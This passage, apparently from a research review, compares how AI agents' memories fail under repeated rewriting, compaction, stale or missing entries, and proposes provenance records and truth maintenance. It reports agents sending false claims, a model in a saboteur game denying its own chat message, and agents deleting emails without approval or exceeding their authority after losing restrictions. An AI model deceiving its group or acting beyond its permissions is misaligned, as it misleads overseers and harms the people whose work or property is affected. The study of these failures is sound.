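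Using different models is not enough either. The agents that searched for the contact list came from three companies, and GLM-5.2, from a fourth, started the story of the pressure campaign. The Heifer emails give a little more support for using different models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was truthful in all seven of its emails. But GPT-5 also sent seven and made the same kind of false claims as the Claudes. A different model may resist an error, but it needs access to the evidence and a reason to look at it.

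Disagreement helps only if the agents settle it on the evidence. In the saboteur game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, but Sonnet denied having written it. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the time-stamped logs, which should have settled the matter. But Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and some agents could not find the message. In the end Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

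## Repeated rewriting compared with keeping the raw log

Three controlled studies from 2026 each compare agents that keep building on their own notes with agents that go back to the original record. These comparisons give some evidence of how much the way agents keep their notes matters, which the field runs can't show.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they held fixed |
|---|---|---|
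| *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* | How often a model rewrote its lessons, how it grouped past runs, and whether it wrote lessons at all | The past runs that the lessons came from |
| Cerruti and colleagues | Whether a model wrote the memory from the full history or from its own previous version | The histories, the requests and the models that acted on the memory |
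| *More Memory, Worse Agents* | Whether the agent stored past runs, lessons, both, or past runs with temporary guidance | The models, the practice tasks and the limit on added text |

### Lessons from correct solutions

The best-known result in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* comes from puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 19 such puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it go through the same puzzles with the correct solutions at hand, updating its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 54% of them.

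In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 54% is the share that GPT-5.4 got right, although the abstract gives it as the share GPT-5.4 got wrong and the project page uses it both ways. The body of the paper uses it as the share right, the chart shows 10 of 19 (52.6%), and ten repeats averaged 55.8%.

The fall from 100% also overstates the damage. In a follow-up, the researchers took all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. It averaged 58.5% on these. If it had solved the original 19 every time, it would have averaged at least about 79%, so it evidently did not solve them reliably. The 100% is probably due in part to choosing puzzles that the model happened to get right.

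On the 33 puzzles, accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. After one round, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs, although it had solved each of them at least half the time without memory. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time to average 55.1% overall, so the lessons helped with most of the puzzles.

### One pass or many updates

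The researchers compared three schedules for writing lessons from the same past runs:

- The model reads all the runs and writes the lessons in one pass.
- It does this separately for each type of task, and the software joins the results.
- It reads the runs in batches and revises its existing lessons after each batch.

In ALFWorld, which simulates housework, separate passes for each type of task worked best. Updating in batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass. A working agent can't wait until all its runs are finished, but it can update its lessons less often. After 400 steps on the grid puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of new puzzles when it had updated its lessons after every puzzle and 59.0% when it had updated them after every 32.

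To find out which part of an update does the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could see or change when it updated after every puzzle:

| What the model did after each puzzle | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 38.6% |
| Added lessons and rewrote old ones | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
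| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Wrote no lessons and kept the solutions | 76.6% |

These figures don't clearly support the study's claim that rewriting is the most damaging part. Forbidding rewriting gained about 7 points, and also hiding the old lessons gained another 20, so a model can do harm by imitating its old lessons even if it never edits them. With batches of eight puzzles, though, hiding the old lessons no longer helped, and the model wrote so many duplicates that the memory outgrew the context window. The middle rows also seem to come from single runs on 50 puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little.

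### How a lesson goes wrong

The study describes three ways lessons fail. One is misgrouping, where the model merges experiences that don't belong together. The grid puzzles came in six types, and a model that had to write lessons after every eight puzzles often mixed up the types. For example, one lesson about objects inside a frame included a rule about matching shapes from a different type of puzzle.

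A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it holds. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science, one stored lesson was that a source of heat, such as a lighter, "MAY BE NECESSARY to change the state of a food or substance". This is good advice for boiling water but not for freezing it. Over 15 tasks, overgeneralised entries built up about five times as fast in a memory that merged lessons from all earlier tasks as in one written for each task alone.

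The third failure is overfitting. When a model repeatedly saw puzzles of one type, its lessons still worked on those exact puzzles but failed on small variations. The project page's example seems to show the opposite problem, a lesson that became too general. The lesson was about recolouring the largest object and at first mentioned size. After 50 rewrites, the instruction was to find the object with the highest value of some unnamed attribute.

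### Keeping the examples

The researchers also let the model choose whether to keep a solved puzzle as it was, delete it or turn it into a lesson. It filled its memory with solved puzzles and wrote few lessons. The model did no better than without memory when it read only the lessons, but it got nearly the whole benefit when it read only the solved puzzles. A version that could keep or delete puzzles but never write lessons did as well as the version with all three options.

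According to the abstract, agents with this choice doubled the accuracy of those that had to write lessons. The paper's averages over ten runs don't show this doubling. When the model updated after every puzzle, final accuracy was 49.0% with a choice and 43.2% without. With batches of eight, it was 39.8% with a choice and 47.8% without. The settings may have differed in other ways. Still, keeping all the solutions produced the large and steady gain, and having a choice added little.

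Keeping records of past runs also worked well outside the puzzles. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with records of past runs in its context. With three published methods that write lessons from the same runs, it reached 57%, 69% and 75%. Lessons sometimes worked better in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one of these methods and at most 70% with records of past runs. The tables label the records of past runs as summarised, so they weren't complete logs, but as with raw logs, the software added each one once and never merged it with the others.

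Better models also had this problem. The researchers gave four of them full control over their memory in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 28% without memory, peaked at 40%, and ended at 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak but ended at 48%, above the 40% it scored without memory. Some decline from a peak is bound to occur by chance, because the peak is the best of several noisy scores, but DeepSeek's 22-point drop is probably too large to be explained by chance alone.

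### A memory of who may do what

It is hard to say exactly when a lesson about puzzles becomes false. Cerruti and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing permissions, which a program can check. In their test, EAL-Bench, a writer model turns a company's messages into a memory. An executor model then receives the memory and a request, and decides whether to carry the request out. A ledger hidden from both models tracks what is actually allowed, based only on the valid approvals.

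The catering case described earlier runs through the system like this:

1. The approver narrows the buyer's $6,000 permission from lunches and coffee to lunches alone, so the ledger now allows only lunches.
2. The writer copies "reception refreshments" from the purchasing system into the permission. The ledger ignores that entry, because the purchasing system can't grant permissions.
3. A request arrives for $6,000 of reception refreshments. The ledger forbids it and the memory allows it, so a false permission has formed.
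4. The executor places the order.

A matching request for $6,000 of lunches is allowed throughout. The test pairs every forbidden request with an allowed one like this, so a memory that blocks everything also does badly.

Neither executor made mistakes when it had a correct memory. When the researchers replaced faulty memories with correct ones and repeated the same requests, the share of forbidden requests that the executors carried out fell from 99.0% to about 0.3% (1 in 390). The errors therefore came from the memory. Swapping one executor for the other changed the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

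Seven models each wrote both free-text memory and typed memory, which has fixed fields for things like the vendor and the spending limit. Each model wrote memory both in one pass from the full history and through incremental updates, where it saw only the previous version and the newest block of messages, as in the formula M(t) = W(M(t−1), B(t)).

| Memory | Forbidden: purchasing | Forbidden: cybersecurity | Forbidden: finance | Forbidden: average | Allowed: average |
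|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, written once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Text, updated | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed, written once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Typed, updated | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Typed, rebuilt every three blocks | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 96.0% |

The columns show how many forbidden and allowed requests the executors carried out. With typed memory, updating the memory instead of writing it once raised the average share of forbidden requests carried out from 0.8% to 27.7%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third block lowered that average to 4.3%.

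The software discarded about half of the updates to free-text memory because they exceeded the size limit. Discarding an update keeps out any new false permissions, which helps make free text look safer than typed memory under updating, but it also keeps out new valid ones.

### How false permissions form

Cerruti and colleagues traced each false permission to the update that introduced it. In purchasing and finance, the writer had nearly always recorded an old permission as current after someone merely repeated it. In one case, a buyer could spend up to $9,500 on computing and storage credits. Two system notices then mentioned that a data migration had imported the original figure of $18,000. The writer raised the limit to $18,000 and added managed support to the list of permitted purchases.

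To test this cause, the researchers generated purchasing histories that differed only in how often someone repeated the old permission. With no repeats, the memory allowed 0.5% of forbidden requests. It allowed 17.5% with two repeats and 13.4% with four.

In cybersecurity, the usual cause was a failed update. An officer replaced the whole list of permissions at once, and the writer's new version was too long or had formatting errors. After two failed attempts, the software kept the previous memory, with the old permissions still active. In a test with four of the writers, doubling the size limit cut forbidden actions from 12.5% to 1.6%.

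One bad update is enough to introduce an error, so neither cause is a gradual loss of detail over many rewrites. The error usually stays after that. In purchasing, a memory that had an error still had one after the next update 97% to 98% of the time.

The same misleading notice does little harm to a writer that reads the full history, but the reason is less clear. Showing the incremental writer the six most similar earlier messages made no difference. Perhaps being asked to update a record prompts a model to change something, whereas reading the full history requires it to decide which approvals still count.

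This also explains why the timing of a rebuild matters. In the six-block purchasing cases, the misleading messages came in the last two blocks. A rebuild at the very end left a forbidden-action rate of 2.5%. A rebuild after the fourth block, followed by two ordinary updates, left 48.1%, compared with 38.0% with no rebuild at all. (The last two figures come from single runs and may not really differ.)

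### When the agent's own log enters its memory

A working agent's log also becomes part of its history. To test the effect of this, after each request the researchers added a line to the history recording what the executor had decided, and had the writer update the memory. A control group received the same number of updates with empty notices.

After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permissions based only on the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control group. In one case, the executor correctly referred a $5,700 coffee order to a person because nobody had authorised it. The log recorded this, and the writer turned the entry into a permission for that order.

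The share of allowed requests that executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control group, while forbidden actions rose by only 2.7 points. The loss was largest in cybersecurity, where valid permissions disappeared from the memory. The researchers did not identify which log lines caused this. A raw log of an agent's actions can therefore be entirely accurate and still mislead the model that summarises it.

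### Defences that block legitimate work

The next table compares five defences for incrementally updated typed memory. Its percentages pool all requests instead of averaging the three fields of work, so the starting figure is 23.5%, not 27.7%.

| Defence | Forbidden requests carried out | Allowed requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| An extra field for free-text notes | 14.5% | 91.4% |
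| An instruction about who can grant permission | 15.0% | 89.1% |
| An event log | 9.3% | 68.6% |
| A source filter | 7.3% | 53.2% |
| A rebuild every three blocks | 4.9% | 95.2% |

The source filter deletes a permission unless every message it cites came from someone who can grant one. It removed many valid permissions because they also cited a colleague, and in purchasing, the share of allowed requests that were carried out fell from 96.2% to 12.8%. The filter also kept permissions that cited the right person but had since expired or been withdrawn.

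With the event log, the writer lists only what changed in each block. Ordinary software adds these changes to a permanent log and calculates the current permissions from it. The calculation was always correct, but the writers missed many changes. A missed grant led the executor to refuse legitimate work, and a missed withdrawal left the old permission active. In finance, executors carried out only 24.4% of allowed requests.

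The instruction told writers to "Only record permissions that an authorized approver has actually granted". It cut forbidden actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing and from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance. In cybersecurity it nearly doubled them, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because more updates were badly formatted and failed. It is not known why the instruction had this effect. The notes field helped most writers in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity one writer's rate of forbidden actions rose from 18.8% to 62.5%.

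More memory space gave a clear benefit only in cybersecurity. The researchers also had the models writing memories for purchasing tasks produce up to eight versions and choose the best. This reduced forbidden actions from 11.3% to 8.5%, averaged over all four kinds of memory, but the models often chose badly. With eight versions, at least one was completely correct in 54.2% of cases, and the models picked a correct one in only 23.8%. When they wrote a single version, it was correct in 32.1% of cases.

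### Guidance that the agent throws away

*More Memory, Worse Agents* takes rebuilding further by having the agent write new guidance for each task and delete it afterwards. The agent stores every past run with its outcome. For a new task, the software finds up to five similar runs. The agent can read these runs as they are or have a model extract useful actions from the successes, write a strategy, or list mistakes to avoid. A selection rule favours whichever option has worked on similar tasks.

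Three open models each went through ten rounds of practice in ALFWorld, the WebShop shopping test and ScienceWorld. On new tasks, average success was 59.9% with temporary guidance, 53.5% with stored runs, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both. An agent without memory averaged 40.6%, and stored lessons outperformed it in all nine combinations of model and test.

The agent with temporary guidance also learned which kind of guidance to use, which gave it another advantage over the rest. A separate comparison isolates storage better. Both versions wrote guidance for each task, but one deleted it and the other kept it for later tasks:

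| Model and test | Guidance deleted | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the guidance hurt performance in every case, but much less with the stronger model. Gemma 4, the strongest of the three models, scored highest on ScienceWorld when it stored both runs and lessons (56.3%, compared with 54.1% for temporary guidance), but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

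The effect of lessons depends a lot on their quality. In a test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with wrong ones. On WebShop, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before they were stored. But adding the screened lessons to the agent that had temporary guidance lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

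The study attributes part of the harm from stored lessons to error reproduction, but its evidence is only suggestive. It counted a lesson as harmful-looking if tasks that used it succeeded less often. Lessons from runs that had used harmful-looking lessons were more likely to look harmful themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points in one setting. However, the tasks could have succeeded less often simply because they were hard.

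### The case against raw logs

Rebuilding requires more reading as the history grows. Over 18 blocks of messages, a writer that rebuilds after every third block reads 75 blocks in total, while an incremental writer reads 18. Over 180 blocks, the rebuilding writer reads 5,610, or 31 times as many as the incremental writer. Cerruti and colleagues measured an increase of only 1.2 to 3.0 times, because their histories were short and fixed instructions made up part of the input.

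Modern models can handle a lot of text. In the puzzle study, padding the context from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 with unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. But the history of an agent that works for months will eventually exceed any context window, and none of the three studies rebuilt a memory from a history that long. The agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* avoided this limit by searching their past runs and reading only a few. They did better with five runs than with one or ten.

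A working agent's raw log would also contain mistakes, unlike the solutions GPT-5.4 learned from, which were all correct. In the driving experiment described earlier, the agent did worse when it stored every run than when it stored none of its own, because it copied the bad runs.

A log can mislead its reader even if every line in it is accurate. Cerruti and colleagues gave the executors the complete message history and no memory. The executors carried out none of the forbidden requests in purchasing, but they carried out 33.6% in cybersecurity, compared with 10.5% with incrementally updated typed memory and 0.6% with typed memory written once.

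### What the three studies agree on

All three found that notes written fresh from the original record worked better on average than notes that a model kept and built on. This held for both lessons about tasks and facts about permissions, so it probably doesn't depend on one kind of content. The poor results also did not come from a lack of good evidence, since the agents that did better had the same or similar records.

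The studies disagree on whether an agent should read the raw log itself. On the grid puzzles, the stored solutions beat every kind of lesson. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, temporary guidance beat the stored runs by 6.4 points, and in the cybersecurity cases a freshly written memory was far safer than the log. The results may differ because of what the logs contain. A solved puzzle remains a valid example, but a history of permissions is full of statements that were once true, and the reader has to work out which ones still apply. In EAL-Bench, a writer that did this from the whole history just before the agent acted had the lowest error rate.

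## Whether missing or false information does more harm

A summary of an agent's history can omit a fact the agent needs or record it incorrectly. Tests that compare summaries with full histories don't separate these two errors. A cleaner test varies only one entry that the task depends on, so that it is correct, wrong or missing. A stale entry counts as wrong because it is false by the time the agent reads it. Giving the agent no memory at all is a separate condition because it also removes every true entry.

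In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the harm from missing and false information on 150 coding tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each task depended on one stored record, such as a note on whether the project's rules protect a line of work from overwriting. An agent that wrongly believes there is no protection may overwrite its colleagues' work. The table gives the number of tasks with each outcome, calculated from the published percentages.

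| The record | Correct and safe | Failed without an unsafe action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Wrong | 58 | 28 | 64 |
| Missing | 68 | 68 | 14 |

The agent failed almost as often without the record (82 tasks) as with a wrong one (92). But the wrong record led to more than four times as many unsafe actions as the missing one. The researchers chose tasks that depend on a single record and left the rest of the memory intact, so the result doesn't cover a memory with many gaps.

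### Why a false entry can be worse than a gap

An agent that lacks a piece of information may search for it or admit that it doesn't know, but it tends not to check a false entry. If the bicycle shop's memory held no stock count, the agent could not work out how many tubes to order without calling the stock tool or asking the owner. With a false count of "81 inner tubes" in the memory, it can do the subtraction and has no reason to look further.

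Kwon tested this in *Reclaim Evaluation: A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One*. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46. A planted remark gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model concludes the total is $55. A new session then receives either an empty memory or one with the $55 total but no prices or quantities. The user points out that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for the corrected total. Neither memory contains enough information to work it out, so the model should decline.

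With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 each declined to answer in all 96 trials. With a wrong conclusion in memory, Llama gave a wrong total in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Every wrong total Grok gave was the one stored in memory.

Four of the eight models that Kwon tested (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8) showed no such effect and declined with either memory. Llama also declined in all ten cases where it had made the error itself. Those cases are closer to what happens in an agent's notes, but there are few of them. However, the user in this test says that there is a mistake, which makes it easy to doubt the memory. An agent that reads "$55" without any warning presumably has less reason to decline.

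The four careful models also needed a way to decline to answer. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, they gave the stored wrong total in 72% to 100% of trials. When the memory was empty and a number was still required, the models also gave wrong numbers, although Sonnet still declined half the time, but these never matched the stored wrong total. Invented numbers vary, so someone comparing two answers might notice a problem, whereas a stored wrong number can come back the same every time.

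Stale notes can also do more harm than having no notes. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o cross a frozen lake of 64 squares, some of them deadly holes. It had a note on the safety of every square, but about 14% of the notes were out of date. It walked into a hole in 74.4% of runs with these notes and 28.0% without any, and reached the goal in 14.4% of runs with them and 28.8% without. The effect differed between models, and the test favours having no memory, because the model could see the whole current grid and lost no information without the notes. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found statistically clear harm from stale entries in only one of the memory designs it tested.

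### Planted errors in a record of conversations

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared omissions with distortions in a memory of conversations that included photos. For questions that the system had answered correctly, they edited the stored records so that the needed fact was missing or wrong. One omission changed a saving of "20–40%" in delivery time to "a significant amount". As a control, they reordered the sentences without changing any fact. Each memory then went through its usual later updates before the system answered the question again. The table shows the increase in wrong answers over the control, in percentage points, and what happened to the planted faults.

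| | Fact missing | Fact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong answers, all questions | 25 points | 43 points |
| Extra wrong answers without other evidence | 59 points | 68 points |
| Extra wrong answers with other evidence | 5 points | 10 points |
| Questions with other evidence | 62% | 44% |
| Fault still in memory at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that quoted the edited record | 62% | 97% |

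Overall, distortions did 18 points more harm than omissions, and they lasted longer. A later remark can fill a gap, but it may not replace a wrong value that is already there.

The system more often had other evidence to fall back on when information was missing than when it was false, which gave omissions an advantage. If both faults had an equal share of questions with other evidence, the difference would shrink from 18 points to about 7. But this adjustment probably goes too far. Jiang and colleagues counted a question as having other evidence if the system could still answer it correctly right after the edit. When a wrong value overrode a correct one elsewhere in the memory, they would have counted that question as having no other evidence, so the adjustment would remove some of the harm it is supposed to measure.

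*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested surviving evidence in a way that avoids this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its memory every night from the day's transcript. Before each rewrite, Zou altered 40% of the messages. In one version, Zou gave most of these messages plausible but wrong details. In the other, Zou replaced or interrupted the text with passages or stray words from *Moby-Dick*.

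The model answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly when nothing was altered, 60% with the wrong details and 76% with the *Moby-Dick* text. It had noticed the *Moby-Dick* text, and in one run its memory held 112 notes that marked content as corrupted, although nobody had told it to expect this. For some questions, at least one message with the right answer survived untouched while others were altered. The model got 79% of these right when the alterations were *Moby-Dick* and only 40% when they were plausible details. So a correct copy often fails to protect against a believable wrong one. (The *Moby-Dick* version is not a pure test of missing information, because half of the altered messages kept their original words among the inserted ones.)

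### Why a gap can be worse than a false entry

The shop's agent would notice a missing stock count because it needs the number to calculate an order. It can calculate the order without the cycling club's email, so the missing email could go unnoticed until the club arrives on Friday to collect 15 tubes. A missing restriction is especially easy to overlook because an agent can act without it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced a case much like Summer Yue's deleted emails. An agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was told to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the restriction in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had left it out.

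In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), five models exceeded their authority only when a shortened context left out their restrictions. Such losses are common in ordinary work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that compaction kept about 81% of the users' constraints. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

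For permissions, missing and false information have almost the same effect. An agent that forgets a "lunches only" limit can place a forbidden order for refreshments, and so can an agent whose memory wrongly lists refreshments as allowed, as in the EAL-Bench catering case.

Agents can also fail to notice that they have lost the record of their own actions. Kwon had models play Battleship, a game in which the player fires at squares on a grid to find hidden ships. Without a record of its earlier shots, Opus 4.8 fired 91% of its shots at squares it had already tried, and Sonnet 4.6 fired 77%. Neither ever mentioned that it couldn't tell where it had fired. Opus's average fell from 6.75 hits per game to 0.38, though this was measured on only eight boards. The same two models had declined to guess the shopping total. They probably kept going in Battleship because a player can always fire at some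 square, even without the information needed to choose a good one.

A list with one item missing is similarly misleading. When a note held only part of a shopping list, Opus added up the items it could see and gave the sum as the total in all 96 trials. Kwon then added a line stating how many items were on the original list and how many remained. With this line, Opus pointed out the gap or declined in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 6 of 96.

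### Losing most of the history

A wrong entry usually affects only the questions that depend on it, while a system that discards its old history loses nearly everything. Zou also tested a memory that kept only the most recent messages that fit. With it, the model answered 14% of questions correctly, compared with 60% when it used a rewritten memory based on the transcripts with wrong details. Min and Chen likewise found that dropping old history did much more damage than summarising it, even though their summaries contained many unsupported entries.

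These scores show that a partly false memory can be more useful than hardly any memory, but not that it is safer, because they count "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer as equally bad.

When an agent needs a particular result to continue, a wrong value in its place is no better than a missing one. In *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), four models had to recall results their memory had lost. They got 11.3% of the affected steps right when nothing was added, none when an irrelevant value replaced the lost result, and all of them when the researchers restored the result.

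*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured how a small memory affects accuracy when facts change. GPT-5.4 answered 78 questions about facts that a user had updated during earlier conversations, such as where someone now lived. It got 92% right with the full conversations in view, but 77% when it had only notes of up to 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session.

More space for notes did not obviously help. In a longer test with about 48 sessions, GPT-4.1 mini answered 28% of questions correctly whether its notes had 300 characters or about 7,150, though this test had only 25 questions. Patel attributes most of the errors to facts that the notes had dropped or had not updated, but does not count the two separately, so the fall from 92% to 77% measures both faults together.

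### How one fault leads to the other

One user in Patel's test had tried four Korean restaurants. When asked how many, the agent answered "you haven't mentioned any". The fact was missing from its notes, so the agent made a false claim about the conversation. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had "no information about Rachel", which at least described its notes accurately. If an agent saved the restaurant answer to its notes, the missing fact would become a false entry.

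A missed update has a similar effect, because the old value stays in the memory. *HaluMem*, a 2025 test of memory products that included mem0 and Zep, found that they omitted more than half of the necessary updates. Even when an update succeeds, a search may fail to find the new fact. *SAGE* (2026) traced 13 wrong answers about changed facts in its own memory system. In 11 of them, the store held the newest fact but the search did not return it to the model. If the search returns the older version instead, the model gives a stale answer.

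Lost information also makes false entries harder to correct. In the shopping problem, the user told the model exactly which subtotal was wrong. With only the $55 in memory, neither Llama nor Grok ever found the right total. When the memory held the prices and quantities instead, they found the right total in 99% to 100% of trials. The "lossy" memory in Kwon's subtitle thus contains a false total that can mislead the model and lacks the prices needed to correct it.

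Over a longer job, a single error can make many answers wrong. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight purchases, with a $7 error planted in the first. When the memory kept only the total, about seven of the eight answers were wrong on average, and a correction at the end never worked. Without the planted error, every answer was right. When the memory kept the purchases instead of the total, the models could correct the error if there were fewer purchases, but by the eighth the list no longer fitted into the 200 characters available, and corrections failed again.

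### What decides the answer

The harm depends first on whether the agent can notice the fault. In the Battleship game, the agent did not notice a gap, while in the simulated conversations Opus recognised false text because it came from *Moby-Dick*. A plausible wrong value is harder to spot. Jiang and colleagues had their model review its own wrong answers without telling it that they were wrong. When a distortion in the memory had caused the wrong answer, the model found no fault two thirds of the time, because the memory appeared to support the answer.

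An agent that notices a fault can repair it only if other evidence survives and the agent uses it. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered an agent's memory by hand. When they did this right after the planning stage, the agent accepted the altered plan and followed it to the end. When they did it in the middle of a run, the agent often caught the change because the conversation history still contradicted it. Even with evidence available, missing information can be harder to repair than false information. In *MemDoctor*, the model could reread the original conversation and had up to five attempts, with a warning after each wrong answer. It corrected 67% of the errors caused by distortions but only 30% of those caused by omissions.

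The agent also needs a safe alternative to acting. Kwon gave models a customer-service task with a memory that contained the wrong product exchange and none of the details behind it. Four leading models made a wrong exchange in at most 7% of cases when they could transfer the customer to a person. Without that option, Grok 4.3 did so in 92% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 79% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 still mostly refused, making a wrong exchange in 4% of cases.

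How much a wrong action costs, compared with doing nothing, can then settle which fault is worse. Suppose that in the coding tasks of Peng and colleagues a failure without an unsafe action costs 1 and an unsafe action costs w. Over the 150 tasks, the total cost is

28 + 64w with the wrong record, and

68 + 14w with the missing record.

The false record does more harm whenever w is above 0.8. An unsafe action, such as overwriting colleagues' work, would normally do far more harm than leaving a task undone, so the false record was clearly worse in those tasks.

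A missing entry can do more harm than a false one that is only slightly wrong. If the bicycle shop's memory listed 20 tubes instead of 18, the agent would order 80 when it needed 82. The owner would hardly notice that shortfall, but would certainly notice if the entry were missing and the agent ordered nothing until somebody had counted the shelf.

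## Recording where each entry came from

As Kwon's shopping problem showed, a false entry is easier to repair if the memory links it to the evidence. An entry's provenance is information about who said or observed it, when, and on what evidence.

### What a provenance record contains

On Monday evening the bicycle shop's agent wrote:

> 81 inner tubes on the shelf.

With provenance, the same entry could look like this:

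> 81 inner tubes on the shelf.
> - Source: the stock tool
> - Time: Monday, 9:02
> - Kind: observed
> - Evidence: Monday's log, line 12
> - Depends on: no other entry

The number is still wrong, but anyone who doubts it can open line 12 and see that the tool returned 18.

The time is when the tubes were counted, not when the note was written, because customers may buy tubes in between. The kind is "observed" if a tool returned the information, "reported" if somebody said it, "inferred" if the agent worked it out, and "planned" if it is intended or expected. A "planned" label might have helped the agents in Vending-Bench, which mistook expected deliveries for actual ones. The last field matters most for conclusions. For example, the entry "Stock will be 100" would list the count of 81 and the supplier's confirmation.

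Filling in the fields can also expose an unsupported entry, such as "Supplier delivers next day", for which the agent would have nothing to put under evidence. But provenance can't help with the cycling club's email, because the agent never made an entry for it.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends recording the source's version and a list of unresolved checks. Few tests cover any of this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found that neither of the two memory benchmarks it examined tests whether an agent can trace an entry to its source.

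### Withdrawing a conclusion when its reason fails

Programs that record their reasons are much older than language models. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described a system that stores each belief with its justification. When a belief changes, the system rechecks whether the beliefs that depend on it still have support. A belief can also depend on the absence of another. For example, a delivery agent could believe that a bridge is open as long as it has no report of a closure.

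Suppose the shop's memory holds four entries, and that this time the agent has kept the club's email:

| Entry | Recorded reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The shelf holds 81 tubes | Monday's stock count |
| 2. Stock will be 100 after Wednesday's delivery | Entry 1 and the supplier's confirmation of 19 tubes |
| 3. The shop needs no further order | Entry 2 |
| 4. The club can have its 15 tubes on Friday | Entry 1, or the supplier's confirmation alone |

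On Tuesday evening the owner opens Monday's log, finds the 18 and withdraws entry 1. Entry 2 depended on entry 1, so the system withdraws it too, and then entry 3. Entry 4 loses one of its two reasons but stays, because the 19 tubes on their way are enough for the club however many are on the shelf. Without these records, the owner would have to find entries 2 and 3 by hand, and might delete entry 4 as well.

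Truth maintenance systems also forbid circular support. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) states the rule that a belief can't be among the reasons for its own reasons. This rule could stop the shop's agent from working out the deleted 81 again from its order of 19, but only if the record shows that the agent calculated the 19 from the 81.

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, stored the reasons differently. Each belief carries a label listing every set of starting assumptions that is enough to support it. Let k be Monday's count and c the supplier's confirmation. The labels are then:

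- Entry 1: {k}
- Entries 2 and 3: {k, c}
- Entry 4: {k} or {c}

When k turns out to be wrong, the system removes every set that contains it, and only entry 4 has a set left. Doyle's kind of system marks each belief as held or not held, and the held beliefs must be consistent. De Kleer's can hold contradictory information, because a contradiction affects only what depends on it. An agent with two conflicting counts, 81 and 18, could keep both, and the orders they imply (19 and 82 tubes), until it finds out which is right.

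If a conclusion needs 20 claims and each claim has two alternative sources, the conclusion's label can contain 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of supporting assumptions. McAllester points out that de Kleer's method can therefore need exponential time and space, while a simpler method needs time at most proportional to the size of the stored constraints.

An agent can withdraw an entry without deleting it. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agents' memories, keeps superseded records because they are still the right answer to questions about the past. If the owner asks on Thursday why the agent ordered only 19 tubes, the agent needs the withdrawn entry to answer.

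### Where the reasons come from

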